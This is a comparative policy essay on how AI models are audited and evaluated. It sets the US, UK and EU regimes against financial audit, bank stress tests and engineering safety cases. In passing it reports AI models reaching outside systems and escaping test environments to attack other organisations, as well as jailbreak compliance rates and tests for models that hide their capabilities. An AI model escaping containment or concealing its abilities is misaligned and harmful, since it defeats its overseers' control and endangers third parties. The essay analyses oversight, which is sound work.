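| JPMorgan Chase | 5.5% | Accepted |
| Bank of America | 5.3% after reducing its planned payouts | Accepted |
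| Zions | 4.4% | Refused because of the numbers |

The Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's request to buy back $6.4 billion of its shares and raise its quarterly dividend from one cent to five, according to BuzzFeed News' *Federal Reserve Rejects Citi's Buyback And Dividend Plans* (2014). Citigroup passed the recession test more comfortably than JPMorgan Chase did, but officials found that it could not adequately project revenue and losses for important parts of its global business, and that its own stress scenarios did not reflect all its activities. They had told Citigroup about some of these weaknesses before. No single weakness would have justified the rejection, but together they made officials doubt that the bank's planning process was reliable.

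In effect, the Federal Reserve did not trust a good result when the bank could not explain its own risks. Its estimate for Citigroup might have been right for the recession officials imagined but wrong for one that hit a business Citigroup had failed to model.

The two kinds of failure also required different remedies. Officials showed the banks preliminary results and let them reduce their planned payouts. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs did so and passed. Citigroup could not fix its planning as quickly. The Federal Reserve (2014) extended Citigroup's deadline for a new plan from June 2014 to January 2015, and the bank could not increase its payouts in the meantime.

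The Federal Reserve later gave up most of this power. It exempted smaller and simpler banks from refusals on qualitative grounds in 2017 and most of the others in 2019, keeping such refusals mainly for banks new to the exercise. It said this was because the large banks had greatly improved their planning. Officials could deal with any remaining weaknesses through ordinary supervision, which is mostly confidential.

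The Federal Reserve also faced pressure from banks, which complained that they could not tell what standard they had to meet. In 2016 Congress's audit office recommended that the Federal Reserve disclose more about its qualitative assessments, and in 2017 the Treasury recommended that it stop refusing plans on qualitative grounds alone. This fits the structural explanation, that American officials prefer numbers because they find discretionary judgments hard to defend, but it fits a change of government equally well, since the Trump administration wanted lighter banking regulation. In either case, the Federal Reserve had for several years let its judgment of a bank's management override a passing score, contrary to the usual picture of American regulation.

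### Who pays the auditor

Investors and lenders rely on a company's audit, but the company chooses the auditor and pays the fee. An auditor who refuses to approve the accounts may lose the client. This conflict of interest is worse when the auditor also sells the company other services. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after revealing that it had misstated its profits and debts.

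Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of directors independent of management must now hire the auditor and set its fee, which the company still pays. The auditor may not sell the client most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge must change every five years. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on the internal controls behind the accounts, so an audit now includes more process assurance.

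The Act also ended the profession's system of self-regulation, in which accounting firms reviewed each other. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the SEC supervises. PCAOB staff inspect firms with at least a hundred listed clients every year, and most others every three years. They select some of a firm's audits and read the files to check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for their opinion. These inspections are the part of the financial model most relevant to proposals to copy it for AI, because they give outsiders a way to judge the auditors.

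Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that PCAOB inspectors found problems in 39 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2024. For audits of brokerage firms, the rate was 66 per cent in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). An auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be correct, so these rates do not show how many companies published false accounts. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, adds that inspectors concentrate on selected audits and areas of risk, so their findings may not represent a firm's work as a whole.

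The largest firms appear to have improved considerably. Flook reports in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) that the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 per cent in 2025.

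George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for twelve years, doubts that better auditing explains all of this. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. The rate at Ernst & Young fell from 28 to 5 per cent in a single year. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can ask the board, and then the SEC, to remove findings before publication. The board had approved the previous year's reports together, but it approved these four up to nine weeks apart, and Kramer suspects that some firms successfully challenged their results.

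He admits that he is speculating about a confidential process. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's financial penalties fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, which is at least consistent with a more lenient regulator. But auditors could have improved while the regulator became more lenient, and the published rate cannot separate the two effects.

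Readers know even less about how the audit firms are managed. According to the PCAOB's report on KPMG, the law keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control secret unless the firm fails to address them within twelve months. The PCAOB (2026) applies this restriction to every firm it inspects. The public may therefore learn that a firm did several audits badly without learning about problems in its staff training.

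### Comfort without scrutiny

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made the broadest case against relying on audits. He wrote it after British governments had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors could not examine all of this directly, so they increasingly checked whether an organisation had a system for checking itself. Organisations then changed how they worked to leave the records auditors wanted.

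Power argues that an audit can reassure people without telling them much about the work being audited. An audit's value is hard to test because nobody can easily say what a successful one has prevented. When an audit fails, politicians usually blame the individual auditor and demand more auditing, so failure does little to weaken faith in the method. The certifier of the PIP breast implants fits Power's description well.

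Some audits demonstrably provide information, which is the best reply to the claim that audits produce only comfort. In *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, Michael Minnis (2011) compared private American companies, which can generally choose whether to have an audit. Those with audited accounts paid lower interest rates, and their accounts better predicted their future cash flows. Well-run companies may be more likely to choose an audit, which would explain some of the difference. But if audits produced only comfort, the audited accounts should not have been more informative.

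Oversight also seems to affect how thoroughly auditors examine their clients. Some foreign governments long refused to admit PCAOB inspectors, although auditors in their countries worked for companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors in countries open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and warned more often that a client might not survive. Their clients also showed fewer signs of earnings manipulation. All the auditors' clients were subject to American securities law, so the possibility of an inspection probably accounts for part of the difference.

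Power could answer that inspection moves the problem up a level, since the public must now trust the inspectors. The dispute over the 2025 results illustrates this. One partial check is to count restatements, in which companies correct accounts that their auditors had approved. If the large firms' audits improved as much as the inspections indicate, restatements by their clients should become rarer over the next few years. But a fall would be only modest evidence, because companies also restate less often when nobody is looking for errors.

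## Laws and official documents: the United States and the United Kingdom

An AI rule can resemble an older rule without having come from it. A document that cites the older rule as its source, or a person who brought a method from one institution to another, is better evidence of borrowing. On this evidence, American and British AI assurance has borrowed from cybersecurity, stockbroking and North Sea oil, but much of it came from AI companies and the researchers around them.

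### A framework and a testing office

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the US Commerce Department, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Companies that adopt it sort their work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting in which a system will operate, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers the response to problems. NIST had already published voluntary frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy in a similar form, and it adapted the AI framework's definition of risk from an international standard, ISO 31000. The framework is a form of process assurance that includes testing. NIST does not certify users or set a passing score, which fits poorly with the idea that American officials instinctively prefer numerical measures.

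Government testing of frontier models in both countries instead drew on people from one Californian nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. In early 2023, when neither government had a testing body, OpenAI let the center test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before release. The center's evaluation team, which became METR, was among the first partners named by Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. Its founder, Paul Christiano, became head of AI safety at NIST's new AI Safety Institute in 2024. The two governments agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together, and later that year they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. British and American testing therefore cannot count as two independent national choices.

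The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its AI Action Plan, published a month later, gave agencies more than 100 directives, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), including some for CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. That autumn CAISI published its best-known evaluation, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on nineteen benchmarks and separately tested how easily users could get round their safeguards. Under a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI ranked the models against each other but did not say what rate would be acceptable.

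In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, the evaluations cover cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security risks, and officials are not blocking releases. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) identifies the immediate cause as Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company declined to release it publicly. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, defended the agreements by appealing to "independent, rigorous measurement science". This language fits Jasanoff's account, but it is weak evidence for it because any head of a standards office would probably say the same.

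### The June order and the suspension of two models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the order's classified benchmarks, run by the National Security Agency (NSA), and a period before release in which the government can examine a model. Taking part is voluntary. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains that the rest of the order concerns the government's own cyber defences and the prosecution of AI-enabled crime.

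Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the signed order requests access about a month before release. An earlier draft had requested it 90 days before. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who says Trump postponed signing the stricter draft after industry objections, including some from his former AI adviser David Sacks.

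The secrecy of the benchmarks does not fit Porter's theory, since a score that outsiders never see cannot reassure them. Officials are probably measuring hacking ability because it is fairly easy to measure, and keeping the tests secret so that developers cannot train on them. In August, companies met officials at the White House to settle how the voluntary system would work, and the government kept the rules private too, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them.

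Ten days after signing the order, the administration took the much less voluntary step of directing Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) reports that the directive came at 5.21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 was released, and that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not practically sort its customers by nationality. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the directive came in a letter from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

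Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile users could jailbreak the models. In late June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June the company announced that the remaining controls had been relaxed enough to restore both models. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for how serious a jailbreak is.

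Under the structural explanation, an American agency with the power to block a model should base its decision on a published threshold. The Commerce Department blocked two models over national security and a fear of jailbreaks without citing one. But the explanation depends on the threat of lawsuits, which was weaker here because in 2018 Congress exempted export-control decisions from most review under the Administrative Procedure Act. It was the company, not the department, that wanted a score afterwards, as Black's argument about punitive enforcement would suggest.

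### A watchdog borrowed from Wall Street

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He cited as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices stockbrokers and is funded by the industry and supervised by the SEC. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy add in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the body would test for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, and that review would become a condition of deployment in the United States once it had proved itself.

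*Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes Hassabis citing the speed of AI progress as a reason for his proposal, and notes a similar earlier proposal by Mark Thomas at Lawfare. Hassabis's proposal may also have been a response to the June suspension, which had just shown every developer that the government could shut down a model at a few hours' notice. The suspension gave developers an incentive to make such a proposal, but its link to this one is inferred from the timing.

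Hassabis borrowed his way of funding and supervising an assessor from finance, but the organization he proposed would run tests on models, whereas FINRA's examiners mostly look at brokers' records and conduct. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred an approach from aviation, with a federal agency that could block a release from the agency's first day. Both approaches are American, so national tradition cannot explain a choice between them.

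Nguyen and colleagues thought a FINRA-style organization could work but saw serious gaps. Having companies pay their own evaluators resembles the arrangement before the 2008 crash, when issuers paid the credit-rating agencies. A frontier evaluator would also quickly produce findings that are national security secrets, which FINRA examinations never have. And because a test result may no longer hold once the model changes, they advised certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single score. Personnel link this proposal to federal agencies. Elham Tabassi led the work on NIST's risk framework, and Vinh Nguyen was chief AI officer at the NSA, which now runs the classified benchmarks.

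By early September the White House was considering a FINRA-style body or a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, cites a Politico report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called Trump in August with concerns about a national regulator. She sees a pattern in which proposals for binding review become voluntary after contact from the industry.

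### The accord and its four layers

Zuckerberg also drafted the AI industry accord that followed. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation he had at a state dinner. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and administration officials helped shape it. Trump signed the accord with Huang, Zuckerberg, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder attended, but neither company signed.

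News reports call the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and commits the company to four layers of controls and audits. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces most of the text. In December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

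| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack systems | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
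| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the controls teams and auditors, and see that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

In 2023, Biden had obtained voluntary promises from seven companies, including outside testing of models before release, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The accord is mainly process assurance. Its first layer involves technical monitoring, but the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended". Since the company sets those intentions, an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as intended.

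The December timetable makes this worse for a month, because the companies must hire an auditor before they must have any minimum standards. The auditor may at first have nothing fixed to audit against. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The four layers closely resemble the Sarbanes-Oxley rules that followed Enron's collapse. They are at least as similar to Facebook's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission over users' privacy. The settlement required the company to run a privacy programme under designated compliance officers, submit to an independent assessment every two years and create an independent privacy committee of its board. Zuckerberg ran the company under that arrangement for years. Jay Clayton, who chairs the AI task force, is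 a former chair of the SEC. Published accounts of the drafting name the people involved but don't mention any templates, so it is not yet clear whether the drafters used either one as a model.

The clause that mentions hacking has a clearer source. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects it to recent admissions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached outside systems during tests. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began reaching outside systems, as Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A board committee that hears directly from auditors is a sensible response to such a failure, if its members are prepared to act on what they hear.

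The accord lacks the features that give financial audit most of its force: penalties, a duty to publish the findings and a body to inspect the auditors. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Ro Khanna (2026), who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, objected that other industries are not trusted this way: "We do not let airlines certify their own planes". The signatories conceded that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

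### State laws and the audits they left out

California already had a law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It applies most fully to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a frontier safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. According to the law's opening findings, leading developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 is a documented case of company practice becoming law.

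California's SB 53 requires developers to explain their approach to outside assessment but does not require them to undergo one. A July 2025 draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. New York legislators also removed an annual audit requirement from the RAISE Act before passing it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she said that it built on California's framework. She also secured an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. In Illinois, House Bill 3506, introduced in 2025, proposed requiring large developers to hire a reputable third-party auditor every year.

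The state laws use numbers to define which companies they cover and how large a disaster counts as catastrophic, but each developer still chooses the level of capability at which it will add safeguards. The numbers are therefore weaker evidence of the American taste for quantification than they might seem.

*The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, addresses independent verification at the federal level. Its definitions refer to the size of a model's expected benefits as well as its catastrophic risks, which resembles the cost-benefit analysis of older American agencies. The draft is evidence of what legislators are considering, but it is too early to read much into it, given what happened to the audit clauses in California and New York.

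### Britain's testers and its assurance market

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with £100 million, and said the model was the taskforce that bought Covid vaccines. That model was a way to act quickly by bringing in outsiders, giving them money and letting them report to the top of government. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair, and senior researchers joined from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November.

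The institute tests whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons, hack or act autonomously, and whether their safeguards are weak. It had evaluated more than thirty models by the end of 2025, and it provides its testing software, Inspect, for free. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. Its staff learned their methods largely at the companies whose models they now test, which helps them find problems but may also lead them to overlook the same problems the companies do.

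UK policy on private assurance developed separately. A government advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, published a first roadmap in 2021 that drew on auditing and certification in other industries. Its successor is the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025. The government judged it too early to certify assurance processes, so it decided to start with the people who carry them out. It promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills assessors need. The roadmap covers AI across the economy, so it is only indirectly relevant to frontier models.

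The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept both policies. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that the institute would not work on bias or free speech. It had also promised legislation on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

### The safety case, from Piper Alpha to frontier models

Britain's most distinctive contribution to AI assurance predates both policies. On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump and fitted a temporary cover. The night shift, unaware of this, started the pump when another one failed. Gas leaked past the cover and ignited. The platform had a permit system meant to pass on this sort of information, but it worked badly, and government inspectors had visited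 without noticing.

Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case showing that it had identified and controlled the major hazards on its installation. Nuclear sites and large chemical plants already produced similar documents. Cullen also wanted to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Regulations to this effect followed in 1992. Operators had to reduce risks as far as was reasonably practicable, a test that leaves them to choose the means and persuade the regulator.

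The spread of safety cases from oil platforms to AI is well documented, but it happened more through research papers than through British regulators. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) took the idea from other industries and sorted the arguments a developer might make for an AI system's safety. The developer might argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), some of them at the British institute, then applied the first of these arguments to hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start from the claim that a model does not add unacceptable cyber risk, list the ways it could, devise tasks to represent each, and use test results as evidence. They present the argument in a notation that safety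 engineers already used.

The Nimrod Review shows how a safety case can fail. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all fourteen people on board. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors, had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire, and had left some 40 per cent of hazards "open". The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years' service must be safe, so they treated the document as a formality. Haddon-Cave also thought that many military safety cases were too long and obscure, and that outside contractors wrote too many of them.

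Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more generally in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She proposed beginning instead by trying to show how the system could cause harm.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. He recommended shorter ones, written by people who knew the aircraft, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage complacency. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) answers objections like Leveson's by having writers record the doubts that could defeat each claim and show how they dealt with them. These are good replies, but they depend on a reviewer with the skill and independence to press the doubts. A frontier developer has a stronger commercial reason to reach a favourable conclusion than the Nimrod's engineers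 had, and it lacks the thirty-year service record that they misread.

### How the predictions fared

The American reversals came too fast for culture to explain. A change of party explains why Trump rescinded Biden's order, which, according to The Star, had required developers to share safety test results, but not why he issued his own order on pre-release review seventeen months later. The arrival of Mythos is a better explanation for that order. Lobbying is the most likely reason the review came back voluntary and with a shorter window. The accord is the clearest case of a company's wishes becoming policy, because one of the companies wrote it. The companies did not all want the same thing, though. Amodei signed the accord but had asked for a much stronger regulator.

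Regulatory culture explains the federal government's methods little better. The United States has adopted model tests, secret benchmarks, an export ban and auditors within a few months. Kagan's adversarial legalism is mostly absent, perhaps because so much is voluntary. CAISI also resembles the small, expert federal office that handled new chemicals with unusual flexibility. The government's capacity may matter too. OpenAI argued in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that only the government has classified intelligence and the secure computers for handling it.

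Britain has been steadier. Its institute survived a change of ruling party, which could reflect a lasting national habit or the institute's money, staff and good relations with the companies. Culture doesn't easily explain why British law requires a safety case for an oil platform but not for a frontier model. The better evidence for a cultural explanation is the decision in the roadmap to begin with the ethics and skills of individual assessors. Jasanoff's account of British trust in individual experts would have predicted that decision, whereas industry lobbying and the nature of the technology don't obviously explain it. The government gave a practical reason for it, so the test will come when the science is mature enough to certify methods. If Britain still prefers to certify people then, it will be fair to attribute that preference partly to culture.

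## Laws and official documents: the European Union, China and other Asian states

The European Union regulates high-risk AI systems much as it regulates toys, lifts and machinery, using a method its member states agreed on in May 1985. Until then, the then European Community had tried to write the technical details of each product into law. Every government had to agree, so a single directive could take a decade. Under the 1985 method, called the "New Approach", the law sets only essential requirements, for example that a small child's toy must not have parts the child could choke on. European standards bodies work out the details in harmonised standards.

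These standards are voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows them, authorities must presume that the product meets the requirements they cover. This is called a "presumption of conformity". The product also needs a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. Manufacturers can assess less dangerous products themselves, but they must hire a notified body to assess more dangerous ones.

The method has German roots. A West German law of 1968 on equipment safety already relied on engineers' standards, and the Community's 1973 directive on electrical goods did something similar. But the other governments had a practical reason to adopt it because they wanted a single market and could not agree on the details. The structural explanation therefore fits better than one based on a shared European culture.

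### High-risk systems and the missing standards

The AI Act's essential requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must set up a quality-management system, work out how the software could harm applicants, test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and describe all this in a technical file. The Act doesn't require an outsider to examine the software before it is sold, so the company checks its own compliance, signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database.

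Education and policing systems follow the same route. A notified body is compulsory mainly for biometric systems whose makers have not fully applied harmonised standards, and for AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices. The notified body runs its own tests if the company's are unsatisfactory. Notified bodies, such as the one that missed the fraud over PIP breast implants, therefore have a smaller role in AI than the term "conformity assessment" might suggest.

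Companies still have few standards to follow. The Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and the bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the second deadline as August 2025, while the Council of the EU gives August 2026. The bodies missed both dates, since only one standard was ready by October 2026. To save time, they had decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary, and defers comments from the enquiry to the standard's next version.

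The finished standard, EN 18286, concerns a company's quality-management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, so the standard is a form of process assurance. This focus probably reflects engineers' experience more than a European taste for paperwork, since they have written quality-management standards for decades and have much less experience of measuring AI. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists unfinished standards on cybersecurity and on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision. It also lists a finished one on the competence of professional AI ethicists, so Britain is not alone in wanting to assess people as well as methods.

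According to *AI Risk Management*, a page from the German standards body DIN, the draft standard on risk management requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Two makers of hiring software could therefore tolerate different error rates and both comply, much as they could under NIST's framework.

The EU postponed the rules because the standards were late. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. Most high-risk uses must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* notes that the Commission could have written its own temporary "common specifications". The EU's decision to wait for the standards bodies suggests that the 1985 method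 has become a habit. Lobbying is an alternative explanation. Ben Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) reports that the Commission had considered a pause under pressure from the Trump administration and from European companies and politicians.

Critics also object to who writes the standards. The University of Turku mentions complaints that the process is opaque and that rich technology companies could capture it. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Crum cites a deeper objection from Almada and Radu, that product-safety law is too limited a template for protecting fundamental rights. A committee of engineers that can decide how hot a kettle's handle may get has no special authority to decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

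### A different route for general-purpose models

Product-safety law regulates a product according to its purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models, so legislators added one during the negotiations. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations to have. Their developers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

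A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it with nearly 1,000 participants. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the legal duties still apply to both companies. Signing the code does not bring a presumption of conformity, because only a harmonised standard can do that, and the European Parliament's guide reports that the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026.

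Under the safety and security chapter, a developer writes a frontier safety framework and identifies the systemic risks of each model. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It defines in advance the level at which each risk becomes unacceptable, evaluates the model and reports the results to the Commission's AI Office. The tests must try to bring out the model's full abilities, even if the model is hiding them.

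Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer shows either that it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or that the developer looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception could be important, because few organisations can test a frontier model competently.

The same chapter regulates the company's management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the chapter's eighth commitment, which requires the company to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company must promote a healthy risk culture.

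The study finds that these measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. They look most like the "three lines" arrangement common in banks, where business units are responsible for their own risks, a separate department monitors those risks and internal auditors check both. The White House accord of September 2026 divides the work in a similar way. A European consultation and Mark Zuckerberg's draft produced much the same structure. This suggests that both borrowed from ordinary corporate practice and that national culture mattered little.

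Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, worked with the EU and British governments on their approaches. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, he describes starting from specific threats, such as biological weapons, and measuring how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. He also says the EU wants several independent checks and does not rely only on companies' own assessments. Because he helped shape the approach, his account is better evidence of what officials intend than of what they do.

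### The Commission's powers

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and demand changes. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted in The Next Web, points out that "blocking a model evaluation is finable on its own".

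The European Commission may evaluate a model to check a developer's compliance only if the documents it has obtained are insufficient. It can also order an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its Scientific Panel. The panel consists of 60 independent experts, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). European law gives officials a stronger right to test models than British or American law does, but in routine cases they must review documents first.

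Lawyers disagree about the extent of the AI Office's powers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the Office cannot restrict a model and can only impose fines. However, the Act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that refuses. Scannell's objection is stronger for a model that people can already download, because the developer cannot recall every copy, even if fined.

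Capacity may limit the EU's oversight of AI more than the law does. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. Britain's institute, by contrast, has tested many models without the power to demand access. Skilled staff and good relations with developers can evidently achieve a lot without compulsion, though developers could end voluntary access at any time.

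*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several European organisations complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. This would make the European system more technical without any change to the Act.

### The first inquiries and the research exemption

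In late August the Commission sent information requests to more than thirty AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic attracted the most attention because their models had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained to The Next Web about one of these incidents: "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

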